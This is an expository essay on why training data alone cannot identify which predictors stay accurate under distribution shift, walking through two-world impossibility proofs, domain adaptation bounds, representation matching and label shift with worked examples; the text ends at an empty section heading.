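# Why Training Data Alone Cannot Show Which Predictors Survive Distribution Shift

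## Prediction under changing conditions and the form of an impossibility proof

In supervised learning, an algorithm called the learner takes examples of inputs with their labels and produces a predictor, which is a rule that assigns a label to any new input. Most of the theory assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. In practice they often don't, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner or a company starts selling in another country. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the distribution of the data the predictor is used on. Many of the theorems about when a learner can handle such a shift are negative. They show that without some assumption about how the data arise, no learner can determine from its training data which patterns will last.

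In the usual example, most of the cow photographs in a training set show grass in the background. A predictor can then score well by responding to the cow's shape, the grass, or a mixture of the two, and only an unusual photograph, such as one of a cow on a beach, can distinguish these possibilities. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a real test, in which cow photographs were run through a commercial recognition service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

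They also measured the effect on wildlife cameras, which each stay in one spot and so always record the same background. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error was 19.06% on other images from those locations and 41.04% at nine new ones. The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Cropping each image to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. These figures come from 2018 systems and are out of date, but the theorems cover every possible learner.

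### The basic terms

$X$ is the input and $Y$ is the label. Training examples come from the training distribution $P_{tr}(X,Y)$, and the cases the predictor is used on come from the test distribution $P_{te}(X,Y)$. An environment is a setting with its own distribution $P^e(X,Y)$, such as one hospital, one year or one camera location. The risk $R^e(f)$ of a predictor $f$ is its average error in environment $e$. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the predictor with the lowest average error on the training examples. If nobody knows which environment comes next, a natural goal is to minimise the worst-case risk, $\max_e R^e(f)$, over all environments that might come up. Arjovsky and colleagues adopt this goal.

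A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X)P(Y\mid X)$ and $P(Y)P(X\mid Y)$, and each suggests a restricted kind of shift. Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while the probability of each label given the input, $P(Y\mid X)$, stays fixed. Under label shift, the label frequencies $P(Y)$ change while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed. If cows move to the coast and every photograph shows the animal clearly, the result is a covariate shift, because the picture alone determines the label. If herds grow but cows stand in the same places as before, the result is a label shift. If cows move to the coast and the photographs are blurred, the result is neither. The animal's shape doesn't always identify it, so grass is also evidence of a cow, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often cows stand on grass, which means $P(Y\mid X)$ changes when the cows move.

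The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. No training set, however large, would contain a test input from outside the training support.

### A three-variable model

To predict which relations will survive a change, one needs some account of where the data come from. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and of independent noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use this one, where the second number in each bracket is a variance:

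$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The graph is $X_1 \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_2$, so the first input causes the label, and the label causes the second input. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Each intervention yields a new joint distribution, and hence a new environment.

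Now fit a linear predictor of $Y$ by least squares, in an environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and in another with $\sigma^2 = 20$.

| Inputs used | Weights in general | $\sigma^2=10$ | $\sigma^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

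Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same weight in both environments, but ERM will not produce it. Both inputs are noisy readings of $Y$, the first with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the second with variance 1, so least squares puts nearly all the weight on the second. At $\sigma^2=10$, using $X_2$ as well cuts the mean squared error from 10 to about 0.91. If an intervention then fixes $X_2$ at one million, a case the paper suggests, the predictor fitted at $\sigma^2=10$ outputs about 909,000 whatever $Y$ is, while the predictor that uses only $X_1$ is as accurate as before.

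The same model shows why one can describe a shift as an intervention. Its joint distribution factors along the graph as $P(X_1)\,P(Y\mid X_1)\,P(X_2\mid Y)$, with one factor per equation, so replacing an equation changes only one factor. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) makes the general point that replacing an old causal conditional with a new one gives a joint distribution that is also the distribution after an intervention. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, see this as the reason to use causal models for distribution shift, since one model describes both the observed data and the data that interventions would produce. They add the hypothesis that real shifts change only a few of the conditionals.

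Distribution shifts are a wider class than interventions because, as *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (2021) points out, one can also change a factor in a non-causal factorisation. A change in an observed conditional distribution amounts to an intervention on a variable only if the conditioning set includes whatever matters to that variable's mechanism. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) proves a version of this and warns that datasets often lack some of those variables. For the same reason, *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) separates a shift in a variable's own mechanism from the shift that appears in the data when common causes are hidden.

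### What counts as stable

A stable feature has the same relation to the label in every environment under consideration. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. In the model above, $X_1$ is stable and $X_2$ is spurious. Papers formalize these definitions differently, which matters when comparing their theorems.

Arjovsky and colleagues allow any intervention that keeps the graph free of cycles, leaves the mean of the label $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the noise in $Y$ within a finite range. Across all those environments, a predictor is invariant exactly when it uses only the direct causes of $Y$. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) instead fix the joint distribution of the label and the stable ("semantic") features, and let only the relation between the label and the remaining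 features vary.

Neither definition implies the other. $X_1$ is a direct cause of $Y$, but its joint distribution with $Y$ changes whenever $\sigma^2$ does, so it fails the second definition. A cow's shape is arguably an effect of being a cow. Puli and colleagues can count shape as stable as long as cows keep that shape, but the first definition allows interventions on every effect of the label, so no effect is safe to rely on.

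Under both definitions, stability is a property of a whole set of environments, but a single training distribution describes only one of them or a blend of a few. The impossibility proofs rely on this difference.

### Two worlds, one data set

Most of these proofs share a single pattern. A learner $A$ receives data $D$ and returns a predictor $A(D)$, perhaps with some randomness of its own. Construct two worlds, each with its own training data and its own test distribution, that meet two conditions:

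1. $D$ has the same probability law in both worlds.
2. No predictor does well at test in both: for some $c>0$, every $f$ satisfies $R_1(f)+R_2(f)\ge 2c$.

The output of $A$ depends only on $D$ and on random numbers that have nothing to do with which world is the real one. So by the first condition $A(D)$ has the same distribution in both worlds. Average the inequality in the second condition over that distribution, and

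$$\mathbb{E}[R_1(A(D))]+\mathbb{E}[R_2(A(D))]\ \ge\ 2c,$$

which means that the expected risk is at least $c$ in one world or the other. A good theorem also makes sure that each world, taken alone, has an accurate predictor. Otherwise it would only show that the task was hopeless to begin with.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example that fits this pattern. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training image. Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 if that pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The rules $x$ and $x\oplus y$ agree on all the training images, but they give opposite answers when the pixel is yellow. Suppose the correct label is $x$ in one world and $x\oplus y$ in the other, and the pixel is yellow in every test image. Any prediction that is right in one world is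 then wrong in the other, so the two risks add up to 1 and $c=\tfrac12$. Every learner therefore does no better than a coin flip in at least one of the worlds, although each world has a perfect predictor.

Nobody believes in the second world. Aaronson and colleagues compare it to Nelson Goodman's 1946 riddle about the predicate "grue", which in their version means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "grue" as well as "green". Although the proof does not depend on how plausible the second world is, its plausibility matters a good deal to what one should conclude from the proof.

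The argument assumes only that the output of $A$ depends on $D$, so it covers ERM, cross-validation and any larger network trained on the same data. It also covers monitoring. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers two systems that behave identically in every condition with baseline data, but one breaks its tolerance everywhere else. Any test based on the observed data rejects both systems with the same probability, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate catches the bad system at most 5% of the time.

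The pattern still establishes fairly little. The learner fails in at least one of the two worlds, but it doesn't follow that ours is that world, or that ERM fails on any particular real dataset. The argument no longer holds if one world is ruled out, which a structural assumption can do. Such an assumption is a claim about how the data arise, or how they may change, that the observed distribution does not itself establish. An impossibility theorem can therefore also help in choosing assumptions, because the pair of worlds shows what an adequate assumption has to exclude.

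### Too little data, or the wrong kind

Two models are observationally equivalent if they produce the same distribution of observed data. A quantity is identifiable if the available distribution and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. These definitions separate two kinds of negative result that papers often describe in similar language.

In a finite-sample limit, the two worlds differ on inputs that the training distribution can produce, but a sample of realistic size misses most of them. Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove such a limit in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. They assume covariate shift, strongly linked training and test distributions, and a small class of predictors that contains a correct one for the test task. Even so, the sample size a learner needs grows without bound as the set of possible inputs grows, though enough data would suffice for an input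 set of any fixed size.

When identification fails, a learner could not determine the answer even if it had the exact training distribution, as if from infinitely many examples. More images with red pixels would not help it with yellow pixels. The theorem of Puli and colleagues describes a failure of this kind, in which two families of environments share a training distribution but have different stable features.

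A result by Aaronson and colleagues marks the border. Suppose that the labelling rule is the same in training and test, and that any set of inputs with test probability at least $\epsilon$ has at least $\rho$ times that probability in training. Then a sample of order

$$\frac{d}{\epsilon\rho}\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon\rho}$$

is enough for test error below $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of predictors is. Halving $\rho$ roughly doubles the data needed. At $\rho=0$, where the test distribution includes inputs that never occur in training, the theorem gives no guarantee at all, and its authors say that this covers most of the cases people care about.

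*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) expresses both kinds of limit in one formula. Two candidate curves differ by at most $\varepsilon$ (root mean square) on the window of inputs seen in training, and the learner has $n$ observations with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Any method of choosing between the curves is then correct, in the worse of the two cases, with probability at most $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $n=200$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.071$, this ceiling is 84%, and four times the data raises it to about 98%. But if $\varepsilon=0$, the ceiling is 50% for every $n$. This happens, for example, when one curve is a flat line at zero and the other stays at zero up to the edge of the window and then climbs. According to the paper, only data from beyond the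 window can overcome the limit, but this is strictly true only when $\varepsilon=0$.

Their experiments show that predictors with nearly equal error on the training range can have very different errors outside it. A network trained on noiseless values of $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ had 0.3% error there and 155.9% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. The same architecture with $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as its inputs had the same 0.3% error on the training range, but also 0.3% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. This isn't strictly a failure of identification, because noiseless data can in principle distinguish the sine from its nearest rival in the paper, a polynomial of degree nine.

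### How this differs from no free lunch

This may sound like the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight possible bowls, and each is either tasty or not. After a learner has seen the labels of six bowls, there are four possible labellings of the other two. Any prediction for those two is entirely right under one labelling, half right under two, and entirely wrong under one. If the four labellings are weighted equally, every learner has an average error of one half on those bowls. More generally, with $k$ labels and $n$ inputs, $m$ of them seen, $k^{n-m}$ targets fit the data equally well (*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, 2026).

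Critics have mostly objected to treating all labellings as equally likely. This assumes that seen cases carry no information about unseen ones, so it is unsurprising that learning is then impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) concludes that the theorem may not restrict machine learning in practice, because performance depends on how well a learner's bias fits the problems that actually occur. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker claim that needs no average: every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

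That weaker statement is close to the two-world pattern, but the obstacle in the oatmeal example is still a shortage of observations, which tasting the last two bowls removes. A failure of identification remains even when the whole training distribution is known. It also requires only two candidates, not a vast family of mostly patternless targets. Aguilar and colleagues stress that both candidates can be smooth, so assuming smoothness, which gets around the no-free-lunch theorem, does not decide between them. A preference for simple rules sometimes does. Aaronson and colleagues favour rules that depend on few features, which selects $x$ over $x\oplus y$. A preference for simplicity cannot decide between the two worlds that Puli and colleagues construct, because their candidate rules are mirror images and equally simple.

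## Why unlabelled test data and an unchanged labelling rule are not enough

The learner in the red and yellow pixel example knew nothing about the test images, but real learners often know more. A hospital that buys a new scanner soon has thousands of scans from it, long before doctors have labelled them, and it may be confident that the same scan would get the same diagnosis as before. Researchers call this setting, where the learner has labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, unsupervised domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine which assumptions make success possible in this setting. They find that covariate shift, the assumption people most often invoke, which says that the labelling rule stays the same, helps very little.

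### Three candidate assumptions

Labels are 0 or 1, and $H$ is a class of predictors, such as all thresholds on a line. The learner gets $m$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled test inputs, and returns a predictor $h$ with test error $R_{te}(h)$. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $R_{te}(h)$ is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest test error of any predictor in $H$. A set of assumptions is sufficient if a single learner succeeds whenever they hold, with $m$ and $n$ depending only on $\epsilon$ and $\delta$.

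One candidate is covariate shift (a fixed $P(Y\mid X)$). Another common assumption is that the two input distributions are close, as measured by

$$d=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\bigl|P_{tr}(h\neq h')-P_{te}(h\neq h')\bigr|.$$

This distance only looks at sets of inputs on which two members of $H$ disagree. That makes it possible to estimate $d$ from unlabelled samples, of a size that depends on the VC dimension of $H$. (Some papers multiply $d$ by two.) The remaining assumption is that some single predictor does well on both distributions, so that the joint error

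$$\lambda=\inf_{h\in H}\bigl[R_{tr}(h)+R_{te}(h)\bigr]$$

is small.

### Interleaved points and a re-weighting trap

Let $H$ contain the thresholds $h_t$, which output 1 for inputs below $t$ and 0 otherwise. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, so $d$ compares the probabilities of intervals. Suppose the inputs are twelve evenly spaced points on the line, numbered 0 to 11. The odd points are the training inputs and all have label 0, while the even points are the test inputs and all have label 1.

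Covariate shift holds because every point has one fixed label. The distance $d$ is also small. Odd and even points alternate, so an interval can contain at most one more of one kind than of the other, which gives $d=1/6$. With 1,200 points, $d$ would be $1/600$. But a threshold that fits the training data gets at least five of the six test points wrong, and $\lambda=5/6$.

A second construction keeps $\lambda$ small and lets $d$ be large. It concerns re-weighting, a popular method that weights the training examples so that their inputs resemble the test inputs, then trains as usual. Suppose that training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Test inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1. Among thresholds, $t=0.7$ has training error 0.1 and $t=1$ has training error 0.2, so ordinary training picks $t=0.7$ and labels the whole test region 0.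 Re-weighting puts all the weight on training examples above 0.9, where every label is 1, and so picks $t=1$.

| True label in the test region | Test error, ordinary training | Test error, re-weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The training data and the unlabelled test data are the same in both rows, so the learner can't tell which row it is in. The joint error is 0.2 in the upper row and 0.1 in the lower one, and narrowing the regions can make it arbitrarily small. However, the lower row breaks covariate shift, because inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in training and 0 at test. Ben-David and colleagues fix this in their proof by interleaving the points above 0.9, with training inputs at the odd points and test inputs at the even ones.

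### The two theorems and their proof

Theorem 1 shows that covariate shift and a small $\lambda$ are not enough. For every $\epsilon>0$, there are a training distribution and a distribution of test inputs such that, for any learner and any $m$ and $n$, some labelling rule satisfies covariate shift, has $\lambda\le\epsilon$, and gives the learner a test error of at least $\tfrac12$ with probability at least $\tfrac12$. The theorem requires that, within some region, the sets that members of $H$ label 1 are nested and number more than two. Thresholds meet this condition, and the result extends to linear classifiers.

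By Theorem 2, the same conclusion holds under covariate shift when the assumption $\lambda\le\epsilon$ is replaced by $d\le\epsilon$. The theorem applies to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

Both proofs use the two-world pattern. Let $g$ and $g'$ be labelling rules that agree with the training labels on every training input. On the test inputs, $g$ outputs 1 and $g'$ outputs 0. No input occurs in both training and test, so covariate shift holds under either rule. Test inputs arrive without labels, so the learner's data have the same distribution under either rule too. Any predictor $h$ outputs 0 or 1 at each test input, and is therefore wrong there under exactly one of the rules. Averaging over test inputs gives

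$$R_g(h)+R_{g'}(h)=1.$$

Let $G$ contain every possible data set from which the learner produces a predictor with error at least $\tfrac12$ under $g$, and let $G'$ contain the rest. For data sets in $G'$, the predictor's error under $g'$ exceeds $\tfrac12$. Either $G$ or $G'$ has probability at least $\tfrac12$. If $G$ does, let the true rule be $g$; otherwise, let it be $g'$.

### What does suffice

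A small $d$ and a small $\lambda$ are enough when they hold together. Earlier work by Ben-David and others had shown that every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R_{te}(h)\le R_{tr}(h)+d+\lambda.$$

To see why, let $h^*$ be the predictor with the lowest joint error. If $h$ is wrong on a test input, then either $h^*$ is wrong there or $h$ and $h^*$ disagree, so $R_{te}(h)\le R_{te}(h^*)+P_{te}(h\ne h^*)$. Replacing $P_{te}$ with $P_{tr}$ lowers the last term by at most $d$. In training, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which has probability at most $R_{tr}(h)+R_{tr}(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

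This argument doesn't use the covariate shift assumption, which can't replace either of the other assumptions and is redundant once both hold. $d+\lambda$ is 1 in the interleaved example and at least 1 in the re-weighting example, so the bound guarantees nothing in either.

This positive result is less useful than it looks, because $d$ can be estimated from unlabelled data, but $\lambda$ involves the test error and has to be assumed small. The bound also holds for ordinary training, which ignores the test inputs. Ben-David (2012) comments in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that results of this kind answer the question "When is domain adaptation not needed?" The two assumptions are not necessary in every problem, since re-weighting succeeds in the upper row of the table with $d=0.9$. But the theorems rule out a general guarantee that replaces one of them with covariate shift alone.

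### Importance weighting and its price

An obvious complaint is that the proofs keep training and test inputs apart, which makes covariate shift an empty condition. If the supports coincide, it is far from empty. Let $e_h(x)$ be the probability that $h$ is wrong at input $x$, which under covariate shift is the same in training and test. Then

$$R_{te}(h)=\sum_x P_{te}(x)\,e_h(x)=\sum_x P_{tr}(x)\,\frac{P_{te}(x)}{P_{tr}(x)}\,e_h(x),$$

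so a learner that weights each training example by $P_{te}(x)/P_{tr}(x)$ can estimate the test error without any test labels. This is importance weighting. The re-weighting in the table was cruder, because it matched only the probabilities of intervals.

The complaint is correct for unlimited data. Ben-David and colleagues reply that one can give every missing input a tiny probability without changing what their examples show. Strictly, the exact distributions would then determine the right rule, so the failure of identification becomes a limit of finite samples. The question is then how much data a learner needs.

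Under covariate shift, a low training error can sometimes guarantee a low test error. Let $C$ be the smallest value of $P_{tr}(x)/P_{te}(x)$ over all test inputs. Ben-David notes that $R_{te}(h)\le R_{tr}(h)/C$ for every predictor $h$. With $C=\tfrac12$, a training error of 1% guarantees a test error of at most 2%, even if the learner has no unlabelled test inputs. But the training error must be close to zero for this to work. If noise keeps it at 10% and $C=0.1$, the bound is 100%.

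The finite-sample limit of Ben-David and Urner concerns a learner that instead knows a class containing a perfect predictor for the test task. It holds even if $C\ge\tfrac12$ and the class has VC dimension 1. For every finite set of $N$ possible inputs, there is such a class for which no learner can guarantee error at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ (where $\epsilon+\delta<\tfrac12$) if its labelled and unlabelled samples together number fewer than

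$$\sqrt{(1-2(\epsilon+\delta))\,N}.$$

For black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, $N=2^{100}$. With $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, the learner needs about $9\times10^{14}$ examples.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, trace this result to the Left-Right problem, in which one must decide which of two populations a sample came from. An example shows where the square root comes from. A random half of all inputs have label 1 and the rest have label 0. Training inputs are drawn from the whole set, but test inputs are drawn from only one of the halves. Then $C=\tfrac12$, and the right predictor is either "always 1" or "always 0". The learner only has to find out which half the test inputs come from, and its only evidence is a test input that also appeared, with its label, in the training data. As in the birthday problem, such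 repeats are rare until the sample sizes approach the square root of the number of inputs.

The example also suggests why most of the data can be unlabelled, since a few labelled inputs and an enormous number of unlabelled ones produce just as many coincidences. Ben-David and Urner prove nearly matching upper bounds in some settings, where unlabelled test data reduce the labelled sample to the size that the VC dimension would normally require.

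Further assumptions can remove the dependence on $N$. Ben-David gives a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. It assumes that the probability of label 1 rarely changes steeply from one input to a nearby one. For $k$-dimensional inputs and $m$ training examples, the expected test error is at most

$$2\,\mathrm{opt}+\phi(a)+\frac{4a\sqrt{k}}{C}\,m^{-1/(k+1)},$$

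where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest possible test error and $\phi(a)$ bounds the probability of an input around which the labels change faster than slope $a$. Here $C$ compares the probabilities of regions and not of single points, which is a weaker demand. The price is the exponent: with $k=100$, it takes $2^{101}$ times as much data to halve the last term. A stronger assumption about the form of the labelling rule does better. In *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026), a kernel model of the labels lets the learner adapt provably to an unknown covariate shift using only unlabelled test inputs.

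### Matching the representations

The distributions of raw images from two scanners may hardly overlap, which rules out importance weighting. Many methods therefore learn a map $g$ from inputs to a representation $Z=g(X)$ so that $Z$ has the same distribution in training and test, and a predictor that uses only $Z$ has low training error. The bound above seems to support this approach, because meeting these two conditions makes two of the bound's three terms small.

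Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show how matching the training and test inputs can go wrong. In their example, training inputs are uniform on $(-1,0)$, with label 1 above $-\tfrac12$, and test inputs are uniform on $(1,2)$, with label 1 below $\tfrac32$. A rule that outputs 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac32$ and 0 elsewhere is perfect on both. Shifting the training inputs up by 1 and the test inputs down by 1 gives a new input $z$ that is uniform on $(0,1)$ in both sets, but label 1 now means $z>\tfrac12$ in training and $z<\tfrac12$ at test. The training and test errors of every predictor that uses $z$ therefore add up to 1, so the better it does in training, the worse it does at test. Matching has cut the distance $d$ between the input distributions to zero but raised the lowest combined error $\lambda$ from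 0 to 1, and nobody would notice that increase without test labels.

Johansson and colleagues show that matching can fail even when a good matched representation exists. In their example, inputs are points $(x_1,x_2)$ in a square centred on the origin, and the label is 1 when $x_2>0$. Training inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and test inputs fill the other two. Each coordinate alone has the same distribution in training and test, and each predicts the training labels perfectly, because in training $x_2>0$ exactly when $x_1<0$. Both coordinates therefore get a perfect score on the matching objective, but the rule "1 if $x_1<0$" is wrong on every test input, while "1 if $x_2>0$" is always right. Here $x_1$ is like the grass and $x_2$ like the cow.

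Even if covariate shift holds for $X$, it may not hold for $Z$. If $g$ sends several inputs to the same $z$, then $P(Y\mid z)$ averages $P(Y\mid x)$ over those inputs, weighted by how common each one is. Those weights change between training and test, so $P(Y\mid z)$ can change too. An invertible $g$ would avoid this, but it can't make supports overlap that didn't overlap before. Only a non-invertible $g$ could do that, and it may discard information the predictor needs.

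Under covariate shift, matching the inputs and fitting the training data is not always enough. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is, because their upper bound replaces $\lambda$ with the difference between the training and test labelling rules, which is zero in this case. The interleaved points are a counterexample unless $H$ contains the true labelling rule. If it does, $d$ is no longer small, because $H$ can separate odd points from even ones.

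Matching can still work. Johansson and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the training images are plain handwritten digits and the test images show digits over colour photographs, so the supports don't overlap. Earlier studies had reported accuracy above 55% when training on the plain digits alone, above 80% when unlabelled test images were added, and above 95% with test labels. Matching evidently helped there, but no theorem about the unlabelled data could have guaranteed that in advance.

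### When label frequencies differ

Matching could cause errors in the examples so far, but an exact match must cause them if the label frequencies differ between training and test. Suppose half the training labels and nine-tenths of the test labels are 1. A predictor that uses a matched representation outputs 1 with the same frequency $r$ in both. Its error is at least $|r-0.5|$ in training and $|r-0.9|$ at test, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4.

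Zhao and colleagues prove a general version that also covers partial matching. Let $D_Y$ and $D_Z$ be the Jensen–Shannon distances between training and test for the labels and for the representation. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 1. If $D_Y\ge D_Z$, then

$$R_{tr}+R_{te}\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,(D_Y-D_Z)^2.$$

The proof goes from the training labels to the training predictions, then to the test predictions, then to the test labels. The first and last steps cover distances of at most $\sqrt{R_{tr}}$ and $\sqrt{R_{te}}$. The middle step covers at most $D_Z$, because applying a predictor to $Z$ can't increase the distance between two distributions. The three distances must add up to at least $D_Y$, and squaring gives the result. The bound is loose. For the frequencies above and an exact match, it gives only about 0.07. In the interval example, where the label frequencies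 are equal, it gives 0 although the errors add up to 1.

They also trained a matching network on pairs of digit datasets with different label frequencies. Test accuracy rose quickly within ten iterations, then gradually fell while training accuracy kept rising. The theorem would lead us to expect this pattern, but the curves alone don't establish that the label frequencies caused it.

A natural response is to match the representation separately for each label, so that $P(Z\mid Y)$ is the same in training and test. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that this is incompatible with matching $Z$ overall when label frequencies differ, provided that no label's distribution of $Z$ is a weighted combination of the others'. For example, if each of two classes has the same distribution of $Z$ in training and test, but their mix is 60:40 in training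 and 40:60 at test, the overall distributions of $Z$ can't agree. They also prove that no transformation of the inputs can make the joint distribution of $Z$ and $Y$ the same in both, because transforming the inputs doesn't change the label frequencies. However, they show that a predictor can still be perfect on both distributions if the matched classes don't overlap.

Their positive result combines matching by label with weights $P_{te}(y)/P_{tr}(y)$ on the training examples, which makes the weighted training error equal the test error. But both steps require facts about test labels that the learner in this setting can't obtain without another assumption. Matching by label is also not always the right choice. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) links it to one causal structure and overall matching to another.

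### Hardness on average

All the lower bounds by Ben-David and his co-authors concern the worst case, and few people expect a real labelling rule to alternate between odd and even points. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) measure average error instead. They assume that covariate shift holds and that the training distribution, the test distribution and the labelling rule are drawn jointly from a prior $\pi$, which the learner knows. The best learner then computes the probability of each label for each test input, given all the data, and outputs the most probable label.

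They also prove a lower bound in terms of the remaining uncertainty about test labels. Let $U$ be the average entropy, in bits, of a test input's label given the data, and let $e^*$ be the best learner's error. With two labels, every learner has error at least $U^2/4+(e^*)^2$, even with infinitely many training examples and unlabelled test inputs. If $g$ and $g'$ from the earlier proof are equally probable, then $U=1$ and $e^*=\tfrac12$, so the bound is again $\tfrac12$.

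The average-case view also shows how much unlabelled data can help under the right prior. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the training inputs lie on a vertical segment through the origin, and the test inputs lie on another vertical segment one unit to the right, at an unknown height. The true boundary is the line from the origin through the middle of the test segment. The unlabelled test inputs show where that line runs, and a single labelled training example (anywhere but the origin) shows which side is labelled 1. The best learner makes no errors, even though the supports are disjoint and $d$ takes its maximum value of 1. This is possible because $\pi$ ties the location of the test inputs to the labelling rule, so the learner knows something about how the problem arose that isn't in the data. Dong and colleagues concede that in practice people often can't specify $\pi$ precisely.

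Without such knowledge, the direct remedy is to label some test data. In the proof of Theorems 1 and 2, one labelled test input would be enough to decide between $g$ and $g'$, because they disagree on every test input. Harder cases need more labels. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) gives a lower bound using candidate models that all produce the same training data and the same unlabelled test inputs, so only labelled test examples can distinguish them. Another option is "testable learning", described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), in which the learner compares the test inputs with the training inputs, then either returns a predictor with low test error or rejects the test sample. This comparison can detect a large $d$, but a large $\lambda$ can be undetectable from the inputs, so the guarantee still needs an assumption about the test labels.

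## One training distribution, two possible sets of stable features

In most of the constructions so far, the test inputs were rare or absent in training. But identification can also fail when every possible input is common in training. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four possible inputs. Even a learner that knew the exact probability of every input-label pair, and knew that exactly one of two features was stable, couldn't tell which one.

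### Two bits and a label

The inputs are two bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the label $Y$ is 0 or 1. The training data combine equal numbers of examples from two environments, with no record of which environment each example came from. Two different processes could have produced these data.

In World 1, $X_1$ is a fair coin flip, and $Y$ equals $X_1$ with probability 0.75. Then $X_2$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. So $X_1$ is stable and $X_2$ is spurious.

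In World 2, $X_2$ is the fair coin flip, and $Y$ equals $X_2$ with probability 0.85. Then $X_1$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, so $X_2$ is stable and $X_1$ is spurious.

Pooling the environments averages the varying rates, 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.85 in World 1, and 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.75 in World 2. In both worlds, then, $X_1$ matches the label with probability 0.75 and $X_2$ matches it with probability 0.85. The two matches are independent, and pooling preserves this because only one of the rates varies. The joint probabilities are therefore products:

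| | $X_2=Y$ | $X_2\neq Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1=Y$ | $0.75\times0.85=0.6375$ | $0.75\times0.15=0.1125$ |
| $X_1\neq Y$ | $0.25\times0.85=0.2125$ | $0.25\times0.15=0.0375$ |

This table describes both worlds, so they are observationally equivalent. Now suppose we use the predictor in a new environment where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Rule | Accuracy in World 1 | Accuracy in World 2 |
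|---|---|---|
| Copy $X_1$ | 75% | 10% |
| Copy $X_2$ | 10% | 85% |

ERM copies $X_2$ because that is right on 85% of the training data and no other rule does better. Whether copying $X_2$ still predicts well after the distribution shifts depends on which world is real.

If each example were marked with its environment, we could tell the two worlds apart. In World 1, $X_1$ matches the label at the same rate in both environments and $X_2$ does not, while in World 2 the reverse is true. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), developed by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses such differences to search for features on which the same predictor is optimal in every environment.

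### Averaging over three test environments

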